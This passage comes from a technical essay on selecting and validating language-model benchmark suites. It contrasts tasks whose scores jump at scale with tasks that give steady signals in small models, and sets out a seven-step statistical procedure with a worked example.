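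The task vitaminc_fact_verification, which asks whether a text supports a claim, provides much better evidence. It has over 54,000 questions, so luck in which questions were chosen can't have produced a visible jump. Tay and colleagues attribute the improvement to two-way reading, as they do for understanding_fables.

"Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute" also reports that U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 62B on snarks and understanding_fables. This doesn't necessarily mean that U-PaLM 8B had learned to do these tasks. Snarks was included in BBES as a task that PaLM 62B couldn't do, and if both models were guessing, U-PaLM would score higher about half the time. The paper shows the smaller models' BBES scores only on a chart, so it is hard to tell a clear success from a narrow lead.

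At 62 billion parameters, U-PaLM made only modest gains over PaLM on the less selectively chosen tests. The commonsense average rose from 80.5% to 80.7%, and the question-answering and reading average rose from 52.2% to 54.3%. After further training on specific tasks, U-PaLM beat PaLM on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, by 1.9 points at 62 billion parameters and 2.7 at 8 billion. The smaller models probably benefited, but these averages don't show that they gained new abilities.

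### Data that would settle it

Google could resolve much of this by publishing more results, without training anything. Each model's answer to every BBES question, at all three sizes, would let others compare the models on identical questions. U-PaLM's scores on the rest of BIG-bench, including the six eligible tasks missing from BBES, would show whether the selected tasks gained more than the others. The criterion that qualified each task for BBES would show the direction in which its baseline is biased.

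Finding out why U-PaLM improved would take two extra training runs from the same PaLM model. One would use ordinary next-token prediction with the same number of tokens and the same learning rates. The other would use the fill-in exercises but keep PaLM's left-to-right reading. If the second run matched U-PaLM on navigate and geometric_shapes, two-way reading couldn't be the main reason for those gains. At 540 billion parameters, each run should take about five days, as U-PaLM's did, and 8-billion-parameter versions would need far less compute.

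## Suites chosen for a steady signal in small models

Developers test most ideas on small models because training a large model for each one would cost too much. For example, to find out which of two collections of web text is better, they train a small model on each and compare the scores. A jump task is useless for this because both models are guessing, so any difference between their scores is luck. They therefore want tasks on which small models already beat chance and keep improving, but the selection rule for BBES excludes those tasks.

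### Four criteria for an early signal

Penedo and colleagues needed tasks with a steady signal in small models to build FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages. They trained separate models of about 1.5 billion parameters in nine test languages and calculated four statistics for each of 197 candidate tasks. Their curves plot scores against training progress for models of one size, so they don't show how scores change with model size.

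Monotonicity measures whether scores rise during training. For each model, they ranked $n$ checkpoints by time and by score. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint $i$, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between checkpoint order and score equals 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and is close to 0 if there is no trend. To be selected, a task needed an average correlation of at least 0.5 across models. Because only the order of the scores counts, a task can pass even if its scores stay nearly flat and then jump at the end. For example, scores of 25, 26, 24, 27 and 60% at successive checkpoints give a correlation of 0.7.

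For the signal-to-noise ratio, they trained four models on unfiltered web text with different random seeds. At each evaluation step $s$, they divided the average score $\mu_s$ by the standard deviation between the four models, $\sigma_s$, and then averaged over the steps:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \frac{\mu_s}{\sigma_s} \ge 20$$

The "signal" is just the average score, so a task can pass even if every model is guessing. On a four-option task where the seeds differ by 1 point, guessing gives a ratio of 25. Penedo and colleagues waived this threshold for tasks with written answers, which are noisier, because they wanted at least one such task in each language. The French version of Mintaka, a question-answering set, was included with a ratio of 6.9.

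The third criterion, non-randomness, catches tasks on which every model guesses:

$$\frac{\text{best final score} - \text{chance}}{\sigma_{\text{end}}} \ge 3$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{end}}$ is the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the last five evaluations. If $\sigma_{\text{end}}$ is 1 point, at least one model must score 28% or more on a four-option task. This criterion probably excludes the most jump tasks, because small models are still near chance on them when training ends.

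Ordering consistency measures whether the models keep the same ranking from one evaluation to the next. If $C$ pairs of models stay in the same order and $D$ pairs swap, Kendall's tau for $m$ models is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Five models form ten pairs, so if one pair swaps order between evaluations, the rank correlation is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Penedo and colleagues averaged this correlation over the second half of training but couldn't find a reliable threshold, so they reported it without using it to select tasks. Some of the tasks they kept have low averages. The Arabic version of Belebele, a reading test, averages only 0.13, so the ranking at one evaluation is a poor predictor of the ranking at the next.

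They kept 84 of the 197 tasks. One of these, the Chinese part of the exam collection AGIEval, has a monotonicity of 0.46, which is below the threshold. Readers can spot this exception because the thresholds and statistics are public, but they can't check BBES in the same way.

The rule can't separate tasks that need a larger model from bad tasks. Penedo and colleagues note that many non-English tests are machine translations with quality problems. Some of the 113 rejected tasks may be faulty, and others may test abilities that appear later. Telling them apart would require larger models.

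### Whether small models pick the right winner

A steady curve is useful only if it leads to the right decision. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this by training models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The 25 collections form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner as the large ones:

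$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order at both sizes}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks from models with 150 million parameters predicted the right winner about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These models used roughly 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter models. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several small sizes did no better for the compute they used.

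The result depended heavily on the task. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, gave useful rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. BoolQ predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks to suit models of this size and say that larger target models would need different tasks.

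Decision accuracy counts mistakes without measuring how much harm they do. Suppose the small models rank the worst of the 25 collections first and put the other 24 in the right order. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, so decision accuracy is 92%, but a developer who uses the top-ranked collection gets the worst one. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates that even with five candidates, 99.5% of pairs must be in the right order to guarantee a choice within five points of the best. That is the worst case, and a typical mistake may do much less harm.

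### Signal and noise

What makes a benchmark reliable for these decisions? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this with 30 benchmarks and 375 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They defined signal and noise as

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}} \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\text{mean score}}$$

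Signal is the spread of scores among different models trained with similar compute, and noise is the variation in score across the final checkpoints of a single run. If 25 models score between 30% and 36%, and each model's score varies with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6/0.5, or 12.

Unlike the FineWeb2 ratio, this one doesn't rise just because a task has a high average score. If 25 models are all guessing, and their scores vary only as much as those of one model's checkpoints, the scores span about four standard deviations. The ratio is therefore about 4, however many answer options the task has.

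Measuring a benchmark's noise across the last checkpoints of one run takes much less compute than training a model repeatedly. To check this shortcut, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run.

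The shortcut could fail on jump tasks, though. A failed run like those in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment could score near zero at every late checkpoint and so look very stable, even though another seed would have succeeded.

On the same kind of multiple-choice benchmarks that *DataDecide* used, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy and so accounted for about 63% of its variation. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The researchers compared their measure of signal with some 20 other measures of spread, and it gave the highest correlation. The 0.791 is therefore probably a little too high, for the same reason that selected benchmark scores are, although many of the other measures gave similar results.

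They then used the signal-to-noise ratio to shorten benchmarks. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by this ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. A subset of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Some of that gain may be luck, because they could look at the results for every subset size before highlighting this one. The shorter test also covers less than a third of the subjects, so it measures something slightly different from the full test.

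A low ratio might also point to faulty questions. Earlier checks had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of these subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But seven would be there by chance on average, and ten or more about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

### Scoring by bits per byte

Developers can often get a steady signal from a jump task by changing how they score it. Instead of checking whether the model gives the right answer, they can measure how probable the model finds that answer:

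$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{right answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

An ordinary English letter takes one byte to store. If a model gives the ten-letter answer "hemisphere" a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, it scores 10 bits over 10 bytes, which is 1 bit per byte. A better model that gives it a probability of 1 in 32 scores 0.5. Lower is better, so the score shows the improvement even though both models would usually write something else and fail an exact-match test.

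Heineman and colleagues compared this measure with each benchmark's usual score. The ratios below come from billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy measures how well results from 150-million-parameter models predict the larger models' ranking.

| Task | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% |
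| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% |

With the usual scoring, the small models' rankings on the two mathematics tests were no better than chance. Scoring by bits per byte instead improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

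Heineman and colleagues' definition of decision accuracy uses the same score for the small and large models, so the 77% for GSM8K measures how well small models' bits per byte predicted larger models' bits per byte, not the number of problems the larger models solved. *DataDecide* tested whether small models could predict larger models' ordinary accuracy, which is closer to what a developer needs. On multiple-choice benchmarks including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, the probabilities that small models gave to answers predicted the larger models' ranking by accuracy more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the compute.

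Bits per byte also doesn't always help with forecasting a score. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to forecast the results of a 13-billion-parameter model, using bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

### Olmo 3's two suites

The Allen Institute for AI used both kinds of scoring to develop its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy suite for small experiments and a main suite for large models. The main suite uses ordinary scores, such as the share of programs that pass their tests. Its tasks were too hard to show improvement in the team's largest from-scratch experiments, which trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

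The easy suite takes tasks from the main suite that have reference answers and scores them in bits per byte. FineWeb2's builders would have dropped a task on which small models were guessing, but the Olmo team could keep it and score it differently. The team checked the two suites' ranges on 25 small models of its own and 70 models from other developers. The easy suite separated the small models, and the best models still had room to improve on the main suite.

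This arrangement works only if progress on the easy suite leads to progress on the main one. Ettinger and colleagues report that rankings on the two suites agreed, but they relied on this link across a very large gap in model size. To choose the mix of training text for Olmo 3, they scored models with only 30 million parameters on the easy suite. The largest Olmo 3 model is about a thousand times that size, whereas *DataDecide* tested decisions only up to 1 billion parameters.

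A model can also assign a higher probability to a reference solution by learning how people phrase solutions, without getting better at finding them. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they scored models on chat logs. They left out tokens that a model quickly learned to predict from a small sample, so that a model couldn't score well just by picking up the style.

The team also removed some benchmarks. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to switch between favouring the more common answer and the rarer one, which changes the score without any change in understanding. CruxEval, which asks for a program's input or output, was also noisy, but it tests a distinct ability, so the team kept it and reported it separately from the average.

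The team kept four benchmarks out of development and didn't run them on Olmo 3 until its release. One was BBH, the suite of hard BIG-bench tasks. The scores on these four played no part in any decision, which guards against fitting the model to the development suites.

### How to set up the tests

The way tasks are run can hide the signal even when the tasks are good. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues compared setups using 26 models of 2 billion parameters and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They varied eight choices, including the number of solved examples, the prompts and the scoring rule. Two of the setups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, disagreeing on 12 of the 15 pairs. A developer comparing training texts could have found that the best one under one setup ranked last under the other.

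To judge the setups, the researchers adapted three of the FineWeb2 criteria: monotonicity, non-randomness and consistent ranking. For small models, they recommend

- scoring the probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length in characters,
- giving five solved examples,
- having the model complete the question with the text of an answer instead of choosing a letter, and
- using several prompts, with either the average or the best score.

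They advise checking the scoring rule and answer format again for larger models. They compared setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better. For the 2-billion-parameter models, answer probability did better in 93% of these comparisons and accuracy in 6%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%.

Answer probability's remaining lead comes almost entirely from non-randomness, where it has a built-in advantage. On the larger models, it won only 44% of comparisons on monotonicity and 52% on ranking, so it must have won about 93% on non-randomness to reach 63% overall. Its chance level counts as zero, so any model that gives the right answer some probability is above chance.

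Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard shows which setup is best. A setup could do well on all three measures while testing only a narrow ability.

### What a steady suite leaves out

A suite that keeps only steady tasks makes scaling look more predictable than it is. In the sample of 46 tasks discussed earlier, only 18 (39%) scaled predictably. A developer who kept just those 18 would see a smooth trend on every one and might conclude that small experiments can forecast most abilities.

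The rule can also lead researchers to choose the wrong training text. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, trained one small model on web text and another on a mixture with more science, mathematics and code. The two models did about equally well on HellaSwag, which gives a steady signal early in training. The second model did much better on a version of MMLU where the model completes the answer. Standard MMLU, where the model picks from listed options, gave mostly noise for small models. Someone who had kept HellaSwag and discarded MMLU as too noisy would have concluded that the training text made little difference.

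Yagoubi and colleagues' competition asked entrants to design tests for small models, and it rewarded tests for measuring the intended ability as well as for being steady. Half of each entry's score depended on how smoothly its curves rose, and 40% depended on how well the test separated the science-trained model from the web-trained one.

A task's reliability can also change with model size. *The Magic Correlations (2026)* examined whether models that do well before fine-tuning also do well afterwards. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the correlation was −0.31 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.32 for models with 1 billion. On HellaSwag, it was 0.99 at both sizes. Someone who drops WinoGrande from a suite after testing the smaller models would lose a task that becomes somewhat more informative at the larger size.

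Some abilities may not show up in small models under any practical test. If a change to the training text helps only with these abilities, a suite chosen for its steady signal will show no benefit. Scores may even fall if the new text replaces text that helped with easier tasks.

### Matching the suite to the question

The two selection rules suit different decisions.

| Question | Steady tasks | Jump tasks |
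|---|---|---|
| Which training text works better in a small model? | Yes, for the abilities tested | No, because both models are near chance |
| Will the same text win in a larger model? | Often, if the larger model isn't too far away in size | No, if the small models are guessing |
| Has a new training method brought an ability to a smaller model? | Rarely, because small models can already do most of the tasks | Yes, with new measurements of the old and new models |
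| Does the largest model still have room to improve? | Often not | Often |
| How common are sudden jumps? | No, because the rule removes them | No, because the rule looks for them |

Google's question about U-PaLM was the third one, so tasks whose scores jump in large models were a reasonable choice. To answer the last question, researchers need tasks chosen without regard to the shape of their scaling curves.

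## A procedure for choosing and checking a suite of jumping tasks

Jump tasks can answer a question like Google's only if luck in selecting them doesn't affect the result. Much of the evidence for the seven steps below comes from studies that shortened benchmarks to save money, using a few tasks or questions to stand in for many. The researchers weren't looking for jumps, but they faced the same risk that a choice based on some models' scores may not hold for other models.

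### Step 1: State the purpose

The choice of tasks depends on what the suite is for. To test whether a training method lets a medium-sized model do what used to take a large one, researchers need tasks on which the medium model is near chance and the large one isn't. To test only whether their best model can still improve, they need tasks it hasn't mastered, however smaller models score on them. BBES combined jump tasks with unsolved ones, but the two kinds bias the baseline in opposite directions, so it is better to list them separately and average each list on its own.

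A list of unsolved tasks should not consist only of tasks that every model fails. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared ways of shortening eight benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Agents' rankings on subsets of the hardest tasks had an average correlation of 0.64 with their rankings on the full benchmark, compared with 0.82 for random subsets of the same size.

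A suite for forecasting also needs tasks that never jumped, to catch false alarms like those in Howe's experiments. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on BIG-bench results to predict scores it hadn't seen. Several times it predicted a jump where none occurred.

### Step 2: Fix the pool and write the rule

The researchers should define the pool without using scores, for example as every BIG-bench task that a program can mark and that has enough questions. Someone should check the answer keys across the whole pool at this point. Before running any models, the researchers then publish a dated plan that gives the thresholds, the prompts and what they will do with undecided tasks. Otherwise they can adjust the thresholds, perhaps without meaning to, until their favourite tasks fit. Any later exclusion needs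 a published reason, and there is none for the six eligible tasks left out of BBES.

Ndzomga kept only tasks with a past success rate between 30% and 70%, and fixed those limits in advance because choosing them by their results would have been circular. Ndzomga tried other limits only afterwards, as a check. *Observational Scaling Laws* went further with its forecasts.

The first version of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gave predicted curves for several tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Four months later, the same researchers checked the curves against 20 newer models, and the predictions held up well.

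BIG-bench results have been public since 2022, so nobody can now write a rule for those tasks without knowing PaLM's curves. Anyone who uses BIG-bench should apply the rule to models whose scores they haven't seen.

Repeating the selection with slightly stricter and looser thresholds also helps. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a similar check when shortening tests for agents that operate a computer. They accepted a number of tasks only if the subset also ranked agents well with one task fewer and one task more. This cut one benchmark from 295 tasks to 50. With 50 tasks, their estimates for agents left out of the selection were off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.0 for random subsets balanced by difficulty. The error was 4.4 with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. The rankings were stable, but the small error at exactly 50 tasks looks like luck.

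### Step 3: Set a minimum number of questions and model sizes

A task needs enough questions to tell guessing from weak ability. Let $c$ be the chance baseline and $m$ the highest true accuracy that still counts as near random. Suppose a guessing model should pass the flatness test 95% of the time, and a model with accuracy $m$ only 5% of the time. The number of questions required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{c(1-c)}+\sqrt{m(1-m)}\right)}{m-c}\right)^2$$

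With four options and a limit of 35%, this gives about 225 questions. With two options and a limit of 60%, it gives about 265, and lowering that limit to 55% raises the number to almost 1,080. Step 6 splits the questions in half, so the task needs twice as many in total. Only nine of the 21 BBES tasks have at least 450 questions. Researchers would have to write more questions for the other 12 or leave them out.

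Five model sizes is a sensible minimum, because three sizes give only two steps and can't show much of a curve's shape. But *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* warns that even with five models, a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden break if the models cover many orders of magnitude. When it plotted dozens of models from many families against a general measure of capability, four of the "emergent" BIG-bench tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves.

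Spacing the model sizes about three times apart in training compute is practical, because the four smaller models together then need about half as much compute as the largest. One extra model in each of the two gaps between PaLM's sizes would have given roughly this spacing.

### Step 4: Test the flat part and the jump separately

A small model counts as near random only if its score rules out a true accuracy above $m$; failing to beat chance is not enough.

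For the jump, the researchers estimate the rise between two models and put an interval around it. They should measure the rise over a fixed multiple of compute, such as ninefold, so that adding a model in the middle doesn't change the verdict. If both models answer the same $n$ questions, let $b$ be the number that only the larger model gets right and $c'$ the number that only the smaller one does. The standard error of the rise is

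$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c'-\frac{(b-c')^2}{n}}$$

The rule then requires the lower end of the confidence interval, roughly the rise minus two standard errors, to meet a set minimum. Researchers put tasks that qualify as neither flat nor clearly above chance on a third list, and either add questions to those tasks or report them as undecided.

### Step 5: Check the scoring rule and the training run

The researchers plot a continuous score, such as bits per byte, next to the task's own score. If the continuous score improves steadily while accuracy jumps, the task can stay in a suite meant to test a training method, but it can't serve as evidence that an ability appeared suddenly. Labelling each task this way takes little extra work, because the researchers can compute both scores from the same models and questions.

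Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, report that changing a model's starting parameters can change its loss by up to 4%. They found that, because of this variation, training several small models is sometimes more useful for a forecast than training a single large one. For a jump task, extra runs are most informative at the last size before the jump, where a model trained with another seed might already succeed. If training the largest model takes nine times as much compute as one run at that size, two extra runs take about 22% of the compute used for the largest.

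### Step 6: Report on questions and models that played no part in the choice

The researchers split each task's questions at random before testing any models, then use one half to choose the tasks and the other to report results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used a similar split to choose models rather than tasks. On each of 14 benchmarks, they picked the best model on one half of the questions and scored it again on the other, repeating this for 200 random splits. The winner's first score was off by 2.4 points on average. They also estimate that a test needs about four times as many questions to halve this kind of error, so splitting the questions is usually easier than adding more.

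The effect isn't always large. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) chose small sets of questions using one half of a benchmark. Sets chosen from all subjects together predicted model rankings on the unseen half almost as well as on the half they came from. The predictions were slightly worse when the questions were chosen within each subject separately.

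With a single split, only half the questions are used to score the suite, and the result depends on which questions land in which half. The researchers can swap the halves and average the two results, or repeat the split many times. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind for choosing prompts. It freezes the list of candidates, uses some of the questions to weight them and the rest to score them, and averages over many splits. Each split of a task pool may produce a slightly different suite, so the average describes the selection rule rather than any one suite.

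Once researchers have seen the results on the reporting half, they may not drop a task from the suite because its jump looks smaller there. Dropping it would mean using the reporting half to select tasks a second time.

New questions don't remove the effects of chance in a training run, so the researchers should also choose tasks using some model families and report results on others.

Ndzomga's results show that tasks chosen using one set of agents can rank other agents poorly. One of the methods tested was greedy selection, which adds one task at a time, always the one that most improves predictions for the agents already in the data. Ndzomga tested the subsets on agents left out of the selection, including later agents and those with different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the greedy subsets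 had an average rank correlation of 0.99 with the full benchmark. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the correlation fell as low as 0.48.

The SciCode subsets had only about four tasks, so the change of agents can't fully explain the poor result there. Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, is clearer evidence of the risk because its subsets had about 86 tasks. Greedy selection averaged 0.61 on it, compared with 0.81 for random selection and 0.92 for the 30–70% rule. Greedy selection had data on only 22 agents there, compared with 101 on Terminal-Bench, which may explain part of the difference. Its success on Terminal-Bench also had little to do with how it chose tasks, since random subsets averaged 0.98.

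Other work also suggests that selection needs data from many models. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), one method that learned from only a tenth of the models still worked well on MMLU, but did no better than random on two other collections of scores. A developer who picks jump tasks from one family of five models has very little data by comparison.

When there are only a few model families, researchers can hold out each in turn. Ye and colleagues had six, and tested their subsets on all 30 ordered pairs, using one family to guide the search and the other to judge the result. For a suite of jumping tasks, researchers can compare the share of selected tasks that also jump in the held-out family with the share of unselected tasks that do. The held-out family must cover a similar range of compute, or its curves may be flat for that reason alone.

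When a claim compares a new model with a specific older one, as with U-PaLM and PaLM, another model family can't replace the older model as the baseline. The researchers should retest the older model on the reporting half at the same time as the new one, with the same prompts and software. Timing matters for models behind an API because they can change under the same name, as Simpson and colleagues found.

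| What is new in the report | Error it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Luck in which questions the models answered | Luck of the training run, peculiarities of the family |
| Training run of the old model | Luck of the first run | Peculiarities of the family, luck in any reused questions |
| Model families | Luck and peculiarities of the models used for selection | Luck in any reused questions |

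None of these changes fixes a wrong answer key or a misleading scoring rule, since both halves of the questions usually share such faults.

### Step 7: Report the full pool and control suites

A gain on selected tasks means more if readers can also see the gain on the whole pool, because a selected suite can be unrepresentative. Ye and colleagues tested how well a new model family's results on a few BIG-bench tasks predict its results on the rest. Random sets of 16 tasks predicted these as well as BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks by their count, and so did a set of eight that they found by trying 5,000 random sets. BIG-Bench Hard was meant to collect hard tasks rather than representative ones, so this isn't a fault in it, but a gain on such a suite is weak evidence of a gain on the other tasks.

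The simplest control is a suite of the same size drawn at random from the pool. Random selection can be hard to beat. Yauney and colleagues counted a set of questions as reliable for a given gap between two models if it ranked models that far apart correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten BBH questions, the best selection method was reliable for gaps of 6 points or more, while most methods needed gaps of about 15. With about 250 or more questions, random selection did about as well as the other methods.

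Some studies find more benefit in careful selection. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted full scores more accurately with better-chosen questions and a better prediction method, except when they had very little data. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) reports a consistent advantage for selected subsets over random ones on time-series data, but only a small advantage for recommender systems. Researchers therefore have to compare their own selection with a control.

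One random suite isn't enough, because random suites can vary widely. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's random subsets had rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.96. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) likewise describes random subsets as often good but unstable. Once the models have answered every question in the pool, drawing 1,000 random suites takes almost no compute and shows the range of gains that an ordinary suite would give.

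As a narrower test, the researchers can use a matched control, pairing each selected task with an unselected one that has the same number of options and a similar baseline score. If the new model gains as much on the unselected tasks, room for improvement explains the gain and the jump contributes little. They should match tasks on the selection half and report results on the other half, because matching on scores introduces its own regression to the mean.

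### One task from candidate to result

Suppose a developer has six model sizes, each with three times the compute of the one before, and wants to know whether a new training method brings abilities to the fourth. One candidate benchmark is an invented task about calendars with 800 four-option questions, which the developer splits into two sets of 400.

The written rule has two parts. First, each of the four smaller models must be near random, with 35% as the limit. With 400 questions, a model counts as near random if it gets 123 or fewer right. Second, the interval for the rise from the fourth size to the sixth, a ninefold increase in compute, must lie entirely above 20 points.

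| Compute (smallest = 1) | Selection half: right answers | Selection half: bits per byte | Reporting half: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 (24.5%) | 1.62 | 103 (25.8%) |
| 3 | 104 (26.0%) | 1.50 | 99 (24.8%) |
| 9 | 101 (25.3%) | 1.39 | 107 (26.8%) |
| 27 | 110 (27.5%) | 1.27 | 116 (29.0%) |
| 81 | 168 (42.0%) | 1.12 | 172 (43.0%) |
| 243 | 262 (65.5%) | 0.96 | 252 (63.0%) |

The first four models pass the test for near-random performance. On the selection half, the largest model correctly answers 190 questions that the fourth gets wrong, and the fourth correctly answers 38 that the largest gets wrong, so the rise is 152 questions, or 38 points. The standard error is 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 32 to 44 points. The task passes this test too, so the developer accepts it.

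Bits per byte falls with each increase in model size, so the developer labels the task as jumping in accuracy but improving steadily on this measure. Two more training runs at the fourth size get 105 and 113 right. All three runs at that size have now failed, but this is still compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so a run with another seed might succeed.

On the reporting half, the rise shrinks from 38 to 34 points, but the task stays in the suite. In a second model family, scores on the reporting half rise steadily, at 26, 31, 38, 47 and 58%, so the developer counts the task among those whose jump did not carry over to that family.

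The fourth model with the new training gets 150 of the 400 reporting questions right, or 37.5%. The old model scores 29.0% on the same questions, so the gain is 8.5 points. The gain would have looked like 10 points if we had used the old model's score from the selection half. The new model alone is right on 90 questions and the old model alone on 56, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 points for the gain.

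Suppose 18 of the 120 tasks in the pool pass the rule, and the average gain on them is 6.2 points. The average gain over the whole pool is 2.0 points, and 95% of random 18-task suites gain between 0.4 and 3.7. The method therefore helps more on the selected tasks than on ordinary ones. But if the matched control gains 5.1 points, most of the extra gain comes from low starting scores, and only about 1 point could be due to the jump.

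### What to disclose

Readers can check a suite like this only if the paper gives them the means. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, includes a checklist for describing the models, which covers their number, sizes and training data and how the researchers counted parameters and compute. A paper that uses a suite of jump tasks should add:

- the purpose of the suite, and the selection rule with the date it was written
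- every task in the pool, with its scores and the reason it was accepted, rejected or left undecided
- the number of questions, chance baseline, scoring rule and prompts for each task
- the number of training runs at each model size
- which questions and model families served for selection and which for reporting
- the version of the baseline model and the date of each test
- gains in points, with intervals, on the selected suite, the full pool and the controls
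- a single file with every model's answer to every question
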